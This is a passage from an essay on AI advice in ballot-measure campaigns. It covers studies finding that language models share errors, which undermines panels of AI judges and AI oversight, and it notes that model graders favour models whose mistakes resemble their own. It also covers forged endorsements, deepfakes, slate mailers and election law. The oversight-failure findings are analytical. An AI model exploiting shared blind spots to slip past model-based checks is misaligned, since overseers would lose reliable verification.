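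Accurate models often agree because they are usually right, which makes it hard to measure how similar they are. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) adjusts for this. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions if their errors were independent. If they do so on 94%, that excess is 12 of the 18 points between chance and perfect agreement, a score of 0.67. The paper's measure also accounts for which wrong answer each model favoured and how confident it was.

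They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models in the same group from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. Advisers who sensibly chose the best models available would therefore be choosing the ones most likely to share errors.

Newer models also tend to make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 cases with a known solution. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would have. The study's five small open models were much less accurate, and their errors were much less correlated.

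In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence followed from another, and used the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but the models' errors were also strongly correlated on sentences that people found clear. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) extended the panel to 32 models on similar tasks and still found the equivalent of only about two independent votes.

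Forecasting is closer to what advisers do with a ballot measure. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini 568 yes-or-no questions that had already been settled on the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training barely changed the correlation. All three models also leaned towards predicting that events would happen, a shared bias that the correlation doesn't measure.

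The 0.77 figure probably overstates how far the models share mistakes. Spiro measured an error as the predicted probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. If two perfect forecasters each give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads, both will be off by 0.5 in the same direction on every flip, so their errors correlate perfectly although neither made a mistake. Some of the 0.77 reflects this kind of unavoidable uncertainty about events. Averaging the three models wouldn't remove it, but human forecasters would face it too.

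The table applies the formula to these results.

| Study | Sources and task | Average r | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiro | 3 leading models, forecasts | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 3 leading models, choosing the better answer | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Kohli | 9 models, sentence reasoning | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small open models, each with two prompts, choosing the better answer | 0.21 | 3.5 |

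(Spiro gives 1.3 for the three forecasting models, which is the formula's limit for an unlimited number of them.)

Legal questions are even closer to ballot measures. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models without internet access on 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had checked. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

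Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that majority voting doesn't help is too pessimistic for someone who doesn't know which model is best. The majority beat 11 of the 15 models and scored about ten points higher than the average model. Still, if 15 models with the same average accuracy had made independent errors, their majority would have been right nearly every time.

### Whether people pick up the models' errors

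These studies measured errors in models, but voters listen to people. Spiro looked for signs that human forecasters had picked up the models' errors, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. If forecasters had started relying on AI, the crowd's predictions should have moved towards the models' predictions by more than new information would explain.

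The predictions did move that way, but Spiro found no clear effect after accounting for the crowd's general movement towards the correct answers. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it can't rule out a meaningful one. It is also a weak test because the later prediction for each question was the first one after 1 February 2023, when ChatGPT was two months old and the models used for comparison had not yet come out. Metaculus forecasters were also far more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them.

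Spiro found that the errors the human crowd made before ChatGPT existed fell on much the same subjects as the models' errors. Both overestimated the chances of technological developments by about 25 percentage points. The comparison covers only five subject areas, but it suggests that models learned some of their errors from what people had written. Rival campaigns could therefore share some of these mistakes even without using AI.

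Campaigns also have a stronger incentive to check than forecasters do. If an AI model overstates a tax's revenue by $2 billion, the campaign against the tax would gain a great deal by proving it, and can afford to hire an economist. Competition should therefore still expose many errors that clearly favour one side. Shared errors are more likely to survive when neither campaign expects to gain by checking, for example because the error would harm people neither represents, or because both think the model is too accurate to challenge. Campaigns on obscure measures may have no money for checking.

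### Using different models

Using models from different companies seems to do little to keep rival advisers from making the same errors. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, and 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models. When Kohli kept only the best model from each of the seven developers, the effective number of votes fell from 2.2 to 1.9. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) also reports that adding a checker from another model family didn't reduce shared errors.

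Models can also be biased when they check each other's answers. When Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' answers without an answer key, the graders were more generous to models that made mistakes similar to their own. One of Alibaba's large Qwen models marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, but 67% of the answers from a more accurate model made by Meta.

Choosing models that make different errors works better. Hossain and colleagues added the five small models to six leading ones, which roughly doubled the effective number of sources, from 1.9 to 3.8, but raised the majority's accuracy only from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI did better alone, at 93.3%. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two of them. The new panels were more diverse and 0.1 to 1.1 percentage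 points more accurate, because the replaced models had mostly duplicated the others.

Some pairs of leading models may also be less alike than these averages suggest. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.12 between Claude and Gemini over 62 tasks, while the other models correlated at about 0.90. But it measured how far responses drifted from what the task required, not whether the models got the same questions wrong. Kohli found that Claude and Gemini had the most similar errors of any pair, with a correlation of 0.60.

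Advisers need questions with known answers to tell which models make different mistakes. The collection of past ballot measures suggested earlier for testing a single AI system would work here too. It would have to include technical measures, since models that make different mistakes about school bonds may still make the same ones about reserve funds.

### Different data, human analysis and official estimates

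The evidence for the other remedies is indirect. Using different data should help when models make the same mistakes because they lack the same information. Two of the ten hardest questions in the Colombian test were about a government resolution that the researchers hadn't included in the prompt, and at most one of the 15 models answered either correctly. A campaign could avoid this kind of error by giving its model the full text of a measure. It could make its analysis more independent by using information its opponents don't have, such as a hospital union's records of how past budget cuts affected clinics. But if both campaigns rely on the same revenue forecast, they will share its errors whatever models they use.

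Having a person do the analysis before seeing the AI's answer probably helps more than consulting a second model. In the physicians' experiment described earlier, the doctors who caught the AI's errors had all reached the right answer first. Suppose an AI model is right 85% of the time. If a second, equally accurate model agrees with it and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, the shared answer is right about 89% of the time. If a human analyst who is right only 75% of the time agrees with the AI, the shared answer is right about 94% of the time when their errors are independent, and 91% when the correlation is 0.2. The analyst would also be right on 75% of the questions the AI gets wrong if their errors are independent, compared with 37% for the second model.

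But a campaign has to pay for the analyst and accept a result it may not like, and it can choose not to publish a result that helps its opponents.

Official fiscal analysts avoid this last problem because they have to publish an estimate whichever side it helps. In California, campaigns and voters can compare an AI model's figures with the official analysis in the state voter guide. But an official estimate is also a single source, so if both campaigns repeat it, their agreement adds no evidence that it is right.

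The office is most useful as a check on AI if it makes its estimate without the models the campaigns use. If it uses the same models, the union, the taxpayers' association and the state will give voters the same figure, and each will seem to confirm the others. The office could guard against this by publishing its own calculation first and then explaining any difference from the models' figures. Both campaigns could use the test on past recessions suggested earlier to challenge the three-year figure for the reserve fund.

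## Forged endorsements and disguised sponsors

Campaigns can deceive voters about who is advising them. They can forge endorsements, hide a sponsor behind a misleading name, or invent supporters. A voter who reasons correctly from such a cue can still go wrong because she is mistaken about its source.

The adviser in the simplified example gives the voter the right advice 74% of the time. A campaign doesn't need to forge a recommendation that the adviser really made, so a forged one will usually reverse the adviser's true position. A voter who follows a reversed recommendation is right only 26% of the time.

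Disguising a sponsor can do more damage, because voters can often choose well by opposing whatever a known enemy supports. A voter might be right 90% of the time by opposing a hostile company. If that company poses as a group of worried consumers and she follows its advice, she will be right only 10% of the time.

Invented supporters create false evidence of agreement. Suppose five neighbours judge a measure separately and each is right 60% of the time. If all five support it, a voter who began undecided should be about 88% sure that it is good. If a campaign made up all five, she has learned only that the campaign wants the measure to pass, and she should still be undecided.

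### Committees with friendly names

The insurers who channeled money through consumer-sounding groups in 1988 hid the cue that helped voters most. In Lupia's exit poll, low-knowledge voters who didn't know the industry's position voted much less like well-informed voters than low-knowledge voters who did know it, which gives a rough idea of the effect hiding it could have. The disguise explains only part of that gap, because some voters would have missed the insurers' position even without it.

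Opponents of Proposition 7, the 2008 renewable-energy measure, could mislead voters about who was funding them without saying anything false. Burnett and colleagues report that Pacific Gas & Electric and Edison each spent more than $13.5 million against it. Yet no major utility signed the opposing argument in the official voter pamphlet or appeared in its list of coalition members. The signers came from groups such as the California Taxpayers Association and the California Small Business Association. A voter who relied on the pamphlet would have learned that taxpayers' and business groups disliked the measure, but not that the electricity companies were paying to defeat it.

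The other side did something similar. "Californians for Solar and Clean Energy" told voters nothing about Peter Sperling, its main funder.

### Slate mailers

A slate mailer is a card or leaflet that recommends votes in many contests. In California, campaigns can buy a place on one. inewsource counted more than 90 active slate mailer organisations there in *Slate Mailers* (2012). Publishers can list popular candidates, without those candidates' permission, alongside paying ones, which makes the whole list look like a party's choices.

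The Los Angeles Times' *Don't get 'Berned' by sleazy slate mailers* (2020) explains that slate mailers are legal if they disclose who produced them and who paid. State law requires an asterisk beside each candidate or cause that paid, and a notice that the publisher is not an official political party.

In 2020, the campaign against Proposition 20, a measure to toughen criminal sentencing, paid $300,000 to the "COPS Voter Guide", according to PBS SoCal's *Slated for deception*. The guide, run by a political consultant, recommended a no vote, but the real law enforcement groups involved supported the measure. Voters who trusted the police and followed the guide therefore voted against those groups' position.

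In 2010, a San Diego mailer called "Election Education Guide" presented itself as a list of the Democratic Party's endorsements. East County Magazine's *DECEPTIVE SLATE MAILER TARGETS DEMOCRATIC VOTERS* (2010) reported that some entries were accurate but that the party had not endorsed two conservative Republican judges on the list. A Democrat who recognised the accurate entries would have had good reason to trust the others.

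Even a true statement about a ballot measure can suggest that a party has endorsed a candidate when it hasn't. In 2026, the mayor of Irvine, Larry Agran, and a council candidate, Scotty Hong, paid for a mailer that promoted both of them and Proposition 1, a housing bond. The words "Supported by the California Democratic Party" appeared under the description of the bond, which the party did support. The county party sent a cease-and-desist letter, because it had endorsed Hong's opponent, Kathleen Treseder, and nobody for mayor. Agran replied that the mailer never used the word "endorsement", according to New University's *DPOC files cease-and-desist letter against Irvine electoral candidates* (2026). Treseder said that about 80% of her district votes Democratic and that many people wouldn't check the party's website.

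Experimental research on slate mail goes back at least to *The Stealth Campaign* (Iyengar, Lowenstein and Masket, 1999). Burnett and colleagues cite it for Lowenstein's concern that moneyed interests can use such mailers to manipulate people who vote by cues. The best evidence of how much a mailed list can do comes from a field experiment with genuine guides. An advocacy group's ballot guides went to randomly chosen precincts, in a study of 320,921 registered voters. The researchers concluded that the guides reversed the outcome of a vote. Turnout and the share of people who skipped the measures didn't change, so the guides seem to have worked by changing minds. Those voters could see which group was advising them. A paid imitation might do as well if nobody reads the small print, but the experiment didn't test that.

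### AI fakes since 2024

Faked political support is older than AI. Congress tried to pass a law against doctored photographs in 1912, after a conman used one that showed him shaking President Taft's hand, according to WPSU's *Voters to face unprecedented levels of AI-generated misinformation in 2026* (2025).

The best-known AI case dates from August 2024, when Donald Trump posted images on Truth Social with the words "I accept!" One was a forged endorsement that showed the singer Taylor Swift dressed as Uncle Sam and asking people to vote for him. Others showed young women in "Swifties for Trump" T-shirts. Some of the women were AI-generated, though at least one was a real supporter. Trump later said that somebody else had generated the images. Swift endorsed Kamala Harris 23 days after his post and mentioned the fakes as one reason for stating her position publicly. More than 400,000 people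 followed her link to the federal voting website within a day, but few forgery victims could reach such a large audience.

Most of the fakes in 2026 were smaller. The campaign of Charlie Kim, a Republican running for Congress in Illinois, posted a Facebook video in which a figure that looked and sounded like Trump called Kim "incredible". Shaw Local's *GOP candidate deletes video of fake Trump endorsement* (2026) reports that the campaign made the video from a stock template and said it only wanted to make people smile. Kim said he hadn't known about the video.

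In Texas, the campaign of Daniel Wong, the interim Fort Bend County judge, posted an AI-generated video of four Black people thanking him for jobs, food and help with electricity bills. Pedler (2026), in *Texas Republican judge faces backlash over AI endorsement video*, quotes the campaign's explanation that a Black Democrat who supported Wong had made it. According to IBTimes UK's *GOP Candidate Shares AI-Generated Video of Black Voters Praising Him*, the people shown were reportedly real, and one had worked for Wong at the polls, but the words weren't theirs. The video may have contained some truth about who supported Wong, but voters couldn't use it as evidence because the testimony about food and jobs was made up.

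Fakers can also invent witnesses against a candidate. Attack of the Fanboy's *What Are the AI Deepfake Videos Targeting Sherrod Brown and James Talarico?* retells an Associated Press report on a false news broadcast about Brown, a Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio. The broadcast used the name and photographs of Haya Akbik, a former intern. She called the statements attributed to her "completely made up". Darren Linvill, a media forensics expert at Clemson University, thought a Russian network called Storm-1516 had probably produced the broadcast.

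A campaign can mislead voters about endorsements without AI. In May 2026, an advertisement for Eric Jones, a candidate for Congress in California, credited the Davis Vanguard, a local news site, with calling him "hardworking, smart, a fighter". The words came from a reader's letter, and the site doesn't endorse candidates. Davis Vanguard's *Vanguard Editor's Note on Eric Jones' Ad* (2026) gives both sides of the exchange.

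| Fake | Time until denial or removal | Reported spread |
|---|---|---|
| Swift's endorsement of Trump | 23 days until Swift responded | Trump's own account, then worldwide news |
| Trump's praise for Kim | About 16 days, after a newspaper asked | No figure |
| Wong's grateful voters | Four days at most | The county Republican Party reportedly shared it |
| Akbik's testimony | X, the social network, deleted the original posts | Some copies shared hundreds of times |
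| The Vanguard's praise for Jones | Apology two days before the primary | Local advertising, no figure |

None of these reports includes a measured effect on votes, so nobody knows whether the fakes changed any. Kim's video was online for about 16 of the 36 days before his primary, and the Jones advertisement ran when many Californians had already posted their ballots. A correction at that stage comes too late for some voters.

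Forged endorsements are probably a small part of AI campaigning. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found at least 164 AI-made or AI-enhanced advertisements by September 2026, costing just under $80 million (The Straits Times, *AI political ads warp reality ahead of US midterms*). By mid-October the spending had passed $137 million, and Republican groups were responsible for about 80% of the advertisements (Amos, 2026, *Artificial intelligence flourished in California election advertising — and divided voters*). Many were obvious jokes, such as one showing a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles as Batman.

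Other forgeries attribute invented statements to an opponent. *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico* (Dale, 2026) describes an 85-second advertisement by the Republicans' Senate campaign committee. In it, a lifelike copy of Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas, read out tweets he had really written and then praised them in words he apparently never used. The invented praise changes a voter's estimate of what Talarico wants if she is voting by cues.

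### Whether people can tell

People are not good at recognising cloned voices. *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports that listeners took a clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80% of the time. They correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

A fake video may not persuade people more than fake text does, though. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger showed Americans an invented political scandal. Nearly half of those who saw it as a video believed it, as did similar shares of those who heard it as audio or read it as a headline. The videos were made with older technology, and better fakes might be more persuasive. Still, the result fits the Irvine mailer, which needed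 only six printed words.

Labels help less than lawmakers might hope. *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports experiments in which people watched a fake video of someone confessing to wrongdoing. A specific warning that the video was fake reduced its influence but didn't remove it, even among people who believed the warning. Campaign labels are often much weaker than the warning in these experiments. The one on the Talarico advertisement was small, mostly faint and in a bottom corner.

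General warnings about deepfakes can backfire. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, found that such warnings made people more likely to think that real videos were fake and didn't make them better at spotting deepfakes.

Doubting real and forged endorsements alike can cause more wrong votes than the forgeries do. Suppose that 5% of the endorsements a voter sees are forged and the rest come from the adviser who is right 74% of the time. If she believes them all, she is right about 72% of the time. If a warning makes her ignore 30% of endorsements, real and forged alike, and toss a coin instead, she is right about 65% of the time. A warning that doesn't tell her which endorsements to doubt helps only if forgeries are very common.

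In Barari and colleagues' experiments, partisans differed greatly in how accurately they judged real videos but not in how they judged deepfakes, which suggests that people call genuine footage fake when it hurts their side. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told AFP, in the Straits Times report, that voters might dismiss real content as "another deepfake" and stop paying attention. A politician who regrets a real endorsement could take advantage of that by calling it fake.

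### Disclosure, official lists and signatures

In Lupia and McCubbins's model, external forces such as checks and penalties help a voter only if the voter knows who is speaking. Forgery deceives voters about the speaker's identity, so the most useful remedies establish who spoke.

Burnett and colleagues proposed printing the names of each side's top three funders on the ballot, where every voter would see them. If a funder was only a front, officials would have to name the real source of its money. Under this rule, the ballot would have named the utilities on Proposition 7.

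The paper describes several problems with listing funders on the ballot. California prints ballots 60 to 70 days before an election, so a company could keep its name off by promising money early and paying after the ballots had gone to the printer. Some funders' names are also useless as cues. Sperling was a part-time Californian with no obvious stake in renewable energy, and few voters would have known what he wanted.

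The lists that California has printed since its 2022 law only partly follow this proposal. They draw on the names in the official arguments for and against a measure, so a company that pays for a campaign and lets a taxpayers' association sign the argument can still keep its name off the ballot. The company's name appears in campaign finance filings, which few voters read. Officials could avoid the printing deadline by adding the largest donors to the online voter guide, where they could update the list until election day.

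Official guides work better against forged party endorsements. California lets six parties print their endorsements in county voter guides, so a Democrat could have checked a slate mailer against the party's official list. In May 2026, San Luis Obispo County left out the American Independent Party's list. The clerk planned to post all six lists online, but then agreed to mail a postcard to every registered voter (Velie 2026, *San Luis Obispo County attempts to rectify voter guide error*). That correction went to the same people as the mistake, which almost never happens with a forged video.

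An official voter guide shows who made a statement, but California doesn't fact-check the statements candidates submit. The guide it mailed to more than 23 million voters in 2026 included one candidate's claim that Israel had destroyed the Twin Towers (Jewish Journal's *Gubernatorial Candidate's Antisemitic Statement in California Voter Guide Draws Backlash* (2026)).

Cryptographic signatures could do for videos what the guide does for party lists. A union would sign a video file with a secret key, and a voter's phone would check the signature against the union's published public key. Changing the file after signing breaks the signature, so nobody could pass off a fake as a video the union had signed. But most genuine videos carry no signature today, and platforms often strip out the data that holds one, so a missing signature proves little. Signatures will become useful against forgeries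 once voters expect to see them.

Until then, people can use a cruder version. When the Daily Herald asked about Kim's video, a White House official said that Trump's endorsements are authentic only if they come from his Truth Social account or from him directly. By that rule, a voter could have dismissed the video immediately. In September 2026, however, the same account posted an AI image of the actor Robert De Niro in a "Trump Is My President" T-shirt, according to Lead Stories' *FAKE Image Of Robert De Niro With 'Trump Is My President' Shirt* (2026). The account shows only what Trump has published, and a signature on the image would have the same limit. To learn De Niro's views, a voter has to look for a statement from De Niro.

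### The law in the United States and Europe

The Straits Times' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* reported in March 2026 that the United States has no federal rule on AI in political messaging and that the state laws are largely untested. Roughly half the states have a law on campaign deepfakes, and Dale notes that many of these only require disclosure. Texas has one of the strictest, with a penalty of up to a year in jail for publishing a deepfake video within 30 days of an election with intent to deceive and to hurt a candidate or influence the result. The Talarico advertisement came out in March, well outside that window. Wong's video appeared 11 days before the election, but a prosecutor would have had to prove intent to deceive, and his campaign said a supporter had sent it the finished video.

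In 2024, California passed two broader laws, one against distributing deceptive election deepfakes and one requiring large platforms to block or label them. In August 2025, federal judge John Mendez struck down both, holding that the first violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech and that the second conflicted with the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. The first law covered fakes of candidates, elected officials and election officials, so it would not have banned a forged video of a union president backing a proposition.

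In 1996, Californians voted for stronger disclosure rules for slate mailers in Proposition 208, but a court struck down the rules on free-speech grounds, according to Capitol Weekly's *Slate mailers leave even savvy voters scratching their heads*.

A narrow ban on false claims of endorsement is probably easier to defend, because it doesn't restrict satire or criticism. According to New University, California already bars candidates from claiming the support of a party they are not affiliated with, and members of party committees can sue. Extending the ban to unions, newspapers and other groups would cover most of the endorsers that matter on ballot measures. It wouldn't cover a true sentence in a misleading place, and Agran defended the sentence in his mailer as true.

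The European Union relies more on disclosure. Since October 2025, its regulation on political advertising has required each advertisement to carry a label identifying the sponsor and the election or referendum it concerns. Google and Meta stopped selling political advertising in the EU rather than comply. The EU's AI Act also requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial, with a lighter duty for obvious satire and art. This requirement took effect in August 2026, so there is little evidence yet on how well it works. The advertising rules don't cover unpaid posts by private individuals, and many forgeries spread that way.

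Penalties deter a forger only if they exceed what he expects to gain, as in Boudreau's experiment. In 2024, the Federal Communications Commission fined the political consultant Steve Kramer $6 million, a large penalty for one fake, for robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in New Hampshire's primary. A jury acquitted him of the state's criminal charges in 2025. A campaign that takes down a video and apologises, as Jones's did, usually faces almost no penalty. Foreign networks like Storm-1516 have even less to fear from American fines. Voters targeted by these networks depend on the person whose name was used to deny the forgery quickly, in a place where those voters already look for that person's views.

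## Whether a vote cast on trust can authorise a policy nobody understands

Suppose a voter's union really has endorsed the AI-designed reserve formula, wants what she wants, and believes the analysis. She and most other voters vote yes, and the formula becomes law, although neither the voters nor their advisers can explain why it should work.

The optimists' view of cues suggests an argument that nothing has gone wrong:

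1. A popular vote justifies a policy if the people in the majority voted competently, choosing as they would have if they had known the consequences.
2. A voter who follows a good cue can vote competently without understanding the measure.
3. So a popular vote can justify a policy that no voter understands.

### What competent votes justify

A ballot measure that passes becomes law regardless of what voters knew about it. If every Californian had voted on Proposition 103 by coin toss in 1988, a yes majority would still have enacted it. But voters' competence matters to whether people have good reason to accept the law as legitimate rather than just obey it.

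Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), an article on government by algorithm, sorts theories of legitimacy into three groups. Instrumental theories judge a procedure by its results. Procedural theories judge it by how it treats people, for example by whether those affected can follow the process and contribute. Mixed theories consider both. Danaher prefers these because judging by results alone could justify cruelty to witnesses if it led to more accurate verdicts, and a purely procedural theory could accept a respectful process that clearly led to bad decisions.

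The claim that competent votes justify a policy depends on the results of voting, and by itself it would also justify government without elections. Danaher borrows the philosopher David Estlund's warning that if good results make decisions legitimate, and some people are better at finding them, it follows that those people should rule. Similarly, if a vote matters only because it matches what informed people would choose, a system that could predict informed choices accurately might as well replace the election. Anyone who objects to that must think voting has some value besides producing competent decisions.

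Competent votes can also add up to a bad decision. Suppose a measure would give 60% of households $100 each and cost the other 40% $1,000 each. If everyone votes competently, the measure will pass, though the losers lose almost seven times as much in total as the winners gain. The majority still owes the minority a reason, and the fact that its advisers' AI recommended the measure is a poor one.

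### When there is no informed voter to compare with

The evidence that cues produce competent votes comes from comparing the choices of poorly informed voters with those of well-informed voters, or with the choices the same voters made once they had complete information. If nobody can follow an AI system's analysis, there is no well-informed group to compare with and no complete information to give voters. A competent vote still exists in principle, because the reserve fund will either last through a recession or run out, but researchers can't show that any cue leads voters to it.

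Voters could wait for the results. Suppose a well-designed fund has a 90% chance of lasting through a recession and a badly designed one has a 70% chance. If the fund lasts through one recession, a voter who began 50% sure that the design was good should now be only 56% sure. After three recessions, which could take decades, she should be 68% sure. Testing the formula on past recessions is quicker, but if the AI used those years to design the formula, a good performance on them proves little.

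Voters can check an adviser's record before the vote, but an adviser who was right about all of the last 20 measures could still have an error rate of up to 14%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. Somebody could also eventually judge the effects of those measures, and the adviser may do worse on a measure whose effects nobody can judge. An AI system that forecast state revenue every month could earn trust as Goldman's astronomer does, by making predictions that voters can check, but a reserve law that voters pass once gives them no such series of predictions.

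The voter's stated goals are the easiest to find out. If she wants stable hospital budgets, researchers could count a yes vote as correct when the formula would stabilise them. But the AI analysis is the only evidence that it would, so they would have to assume the analysis is right, which is part of what they are trying to check. They could detect that a voter misunderstood her union's advice, but not that the union relied on a wrong analysis.

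### Lafont's objection to following others blindly

The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that citizens who blindly defer to others give up self-government, even when the resulting decisions are correct. *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020), her reply to critics, explains that deference is blind when a person has no reason to expect the other's decisions to match the ones they would make themselves if they thought about the issue with the relevant information.

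By this definition, a voter who knows nothing about capital-gains revenue does not defer blindly to her union if she has some reason to think it would decide as she would. She may be wrong about the union, but Lafont does not count that as blind deference. So the drivers who voted against the insurers in 1988 did not defer blindly either, and Lafont calls such informational shortcuts "incredibly useful".

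Unchecked AI analysis can make deference blind even when the adviser shares all of the voter's goals. If the union's view of this measure is no better than a coin toss, the voter has no reason to expect it to match what she would have decided with full information. If the AI is known to be usually right about similar measures, she has some reason, which is enough for Lafont not to count her deference as blind. But *Defending Democratic Participation Against Shortcuts* (Lafont, 2020) describes the absence of blind deference as a minimal, necessary condition for self-government, so meeting it doesn't show that citizens govern themselves.

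Lafont also denies that citizens can adopt a decision as their own just because it is probably correct. Her example is a majority decision to allow gene editing of human embryos, which could rest on the view that editing is harmless or that saving lives outweighs the risks. Each reason commits a person to different views on other questions. A voter who approved the reserve formula on trust faces the same problem on a smaller scale. If the legislature later proposes to skip a deposit after an earthquake, she can't tell whether that defeats the formula's purpose, because she doesn't know why the formula requires the deposit.

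This demand may be too strict. *The Possibility of Democratic Participation*, the philosopher Thomas Christiano's critique of Lafont, points out that under the division of labour in modern societies, citizens often know little about politics and seem to decide on slim grounds. Few people could give the reasons behind most of the laws they support. Lafont's point is more convincing when a decision depends on values, as with gene editing, than when it depends on a forecast.

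### Panels and trust that citizens can withdraw

Lafont applies her objection to citizens' panels too. The political theorists Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren argued in 2012 that people who lack the time to study an issue can reasonably trust a panel's recommendation, and Warren and Gastil made a related case for panels in 2015. Lafont argues that this trust would be justified only if voters could assume that the panel's majority shared their beliefs and values. Unless the panel is unanimous, she says, voters have no more reason to assume this of the majority than of the minority.

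That seems wrong for a voter who doesn't know where she stands. Suppose the panelists are a true random sample of the public and judged independently. After a vote of 21 to 3, as on Measure 73, she should put the chance that she would have joined the majority at about 85%. After a vote of 13 to 11, as on Measure 74, the figure is only 54%. Real panels fall short of these assumptions, and a voter who knows that she usually disagrees with most people about crime should trust a panel on sentencing less. But Lafont accepts that deferring to a majority isn't blind if a person does it because it will usually get her what she wants.

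People seem to care about the same distinction. Lafont discusses a study by James Pow, Lisa van Dijk and Sofie Marien, which found that people were more willing to accept a citizens' assembly's decision when they saw its members as like themselves. It wasn't enough for the members to be ordinary citizens. Respondents wanted members who resembled them on the trait relevant to the issue, as well as members from the opposing side.

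Lafont's stronger complaint is about how votes cast on trust affect everyone else. Suppose a recommendation would win 65% of the vote among people who had considered it, but wins 80% because others simply followed the panel. The result would give a misleading impression of overwhelming support and make it harder for opponents to reopen the question. The same could happen when voters follow unions or parties that have all relied on one AI analysis.

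Defenders of trust reply that citizens can withdraw it. Lafont attributes a version of this argument to the political scientist Jane Mansbridge, who seems to assume that no one defers blindly while citizens can revoke an agent's authority. Lafont answers that people who authorise a dictator don't live in a democracy just because they can change their minds later. The comparison is harsh, since a voter who follows a panel on one measure keeps her vote on the next. But the right to withdraw trust is useful only to someone who can tell when to use it. A voter whose party backs an unpopular war will soon find out. If the reserve formula is flawed, she may not find out until a recession, and although she can then stop trusting her union, the law will still be in force.

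Another reply is that someone else can check the panel. *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024), a post on the blog Equality by Lot, suggests pairing a legislative chamber chosen by lottery with an elected one, so that the public can examine a bill before it becomes law. This protects citizens who pay attention only when someone raises an alarm. On a ballot measure, the voters take the place of the second chamber, so the protection disappears if they all defer to the panel.

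### Danaher's "threat of algocracy"

Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in decisions. He argues that legitimate procedures must let people participate in decisions and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by reducing both participation and understanding. He separates this from the more familiar concern that governments collect data in secret. A system could be completely open about its data and still work in ways that no one can follow.

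Danaher fears that public decision-making will become like an Amazon warehouse, where an algorithm puts each product on whatever shelf has space. The workers know the purpose is efficiency, but they can't find anything without the algorithm. He fears this will happen because each system will look like an improvement when governments adopt it.

He thinks citizens need to know more than a policy's general purpose. If an algorithm picks people for tax audits, it isn't enough for citizens to know that it finds likely evaders. They must be able to examine and challenge the factors it uses, though not every detail. By that standard, telling voters that "the formula protects hospitals in a recession" doesn't give them enough to contest.

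It matters whether the policy itself is opaque or only the analysis behind it. The reserve formula could be a few lines of arithmetic that anyone can apply, even if nobody can reconstruct why the AI chose its thresholds. Citizens could still calculate each year's deposit, see who loses and campaign for a different number. A measure that let the AI set the deposit every year would be much worse, because voters would have approved a decision-maker without knowing the rule behind any of its decisions.

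Danaher weighs the loss of comprehension against the benefits of such systems and doesn't conclude that governments should reject them. Algorithms can detect tax evasion that understaffed agencies miss, and they might be less biased than officials, although he notes that they can also copy human bias. Weighing comprehension in this way fits his mixed view of legitimacy better than it fits his argument's first premise, which makes comprehension a requirement. If benefits can outweigh the loss, an opaque analysis that made a fund much more reliable could be worth accepting. But voters would need evidence of the benefit, and the missing benchmark makes that evidence hard to get.

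### Whether a human endorser restores accountability

Having a person recommend the measure may not solve the problem, even though people can question a union leader and vote her out. Danaher doubts a similar remedy, a legal right to human review of automated decisions, for two reasons. The reviewer may not be able to understand the system either. If experts can understand it, citizens and courts will have to take the experts' word, which replaces rule by algorithm with rule by experts. He accepts that people already depend on experts this way, but thinks it would be better to overcome that dependence than to preserve it.

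An endorser can be answerable by giving reasons that others can challenge, and by losing something if she turns out to be wrong. A union leader who forwards an analysis she can't check is answerable only in the second way. That risk is still useful because it gives her a motive to hire an actuary. But if no actuary could have found the error, she would be punished only for bad luck.

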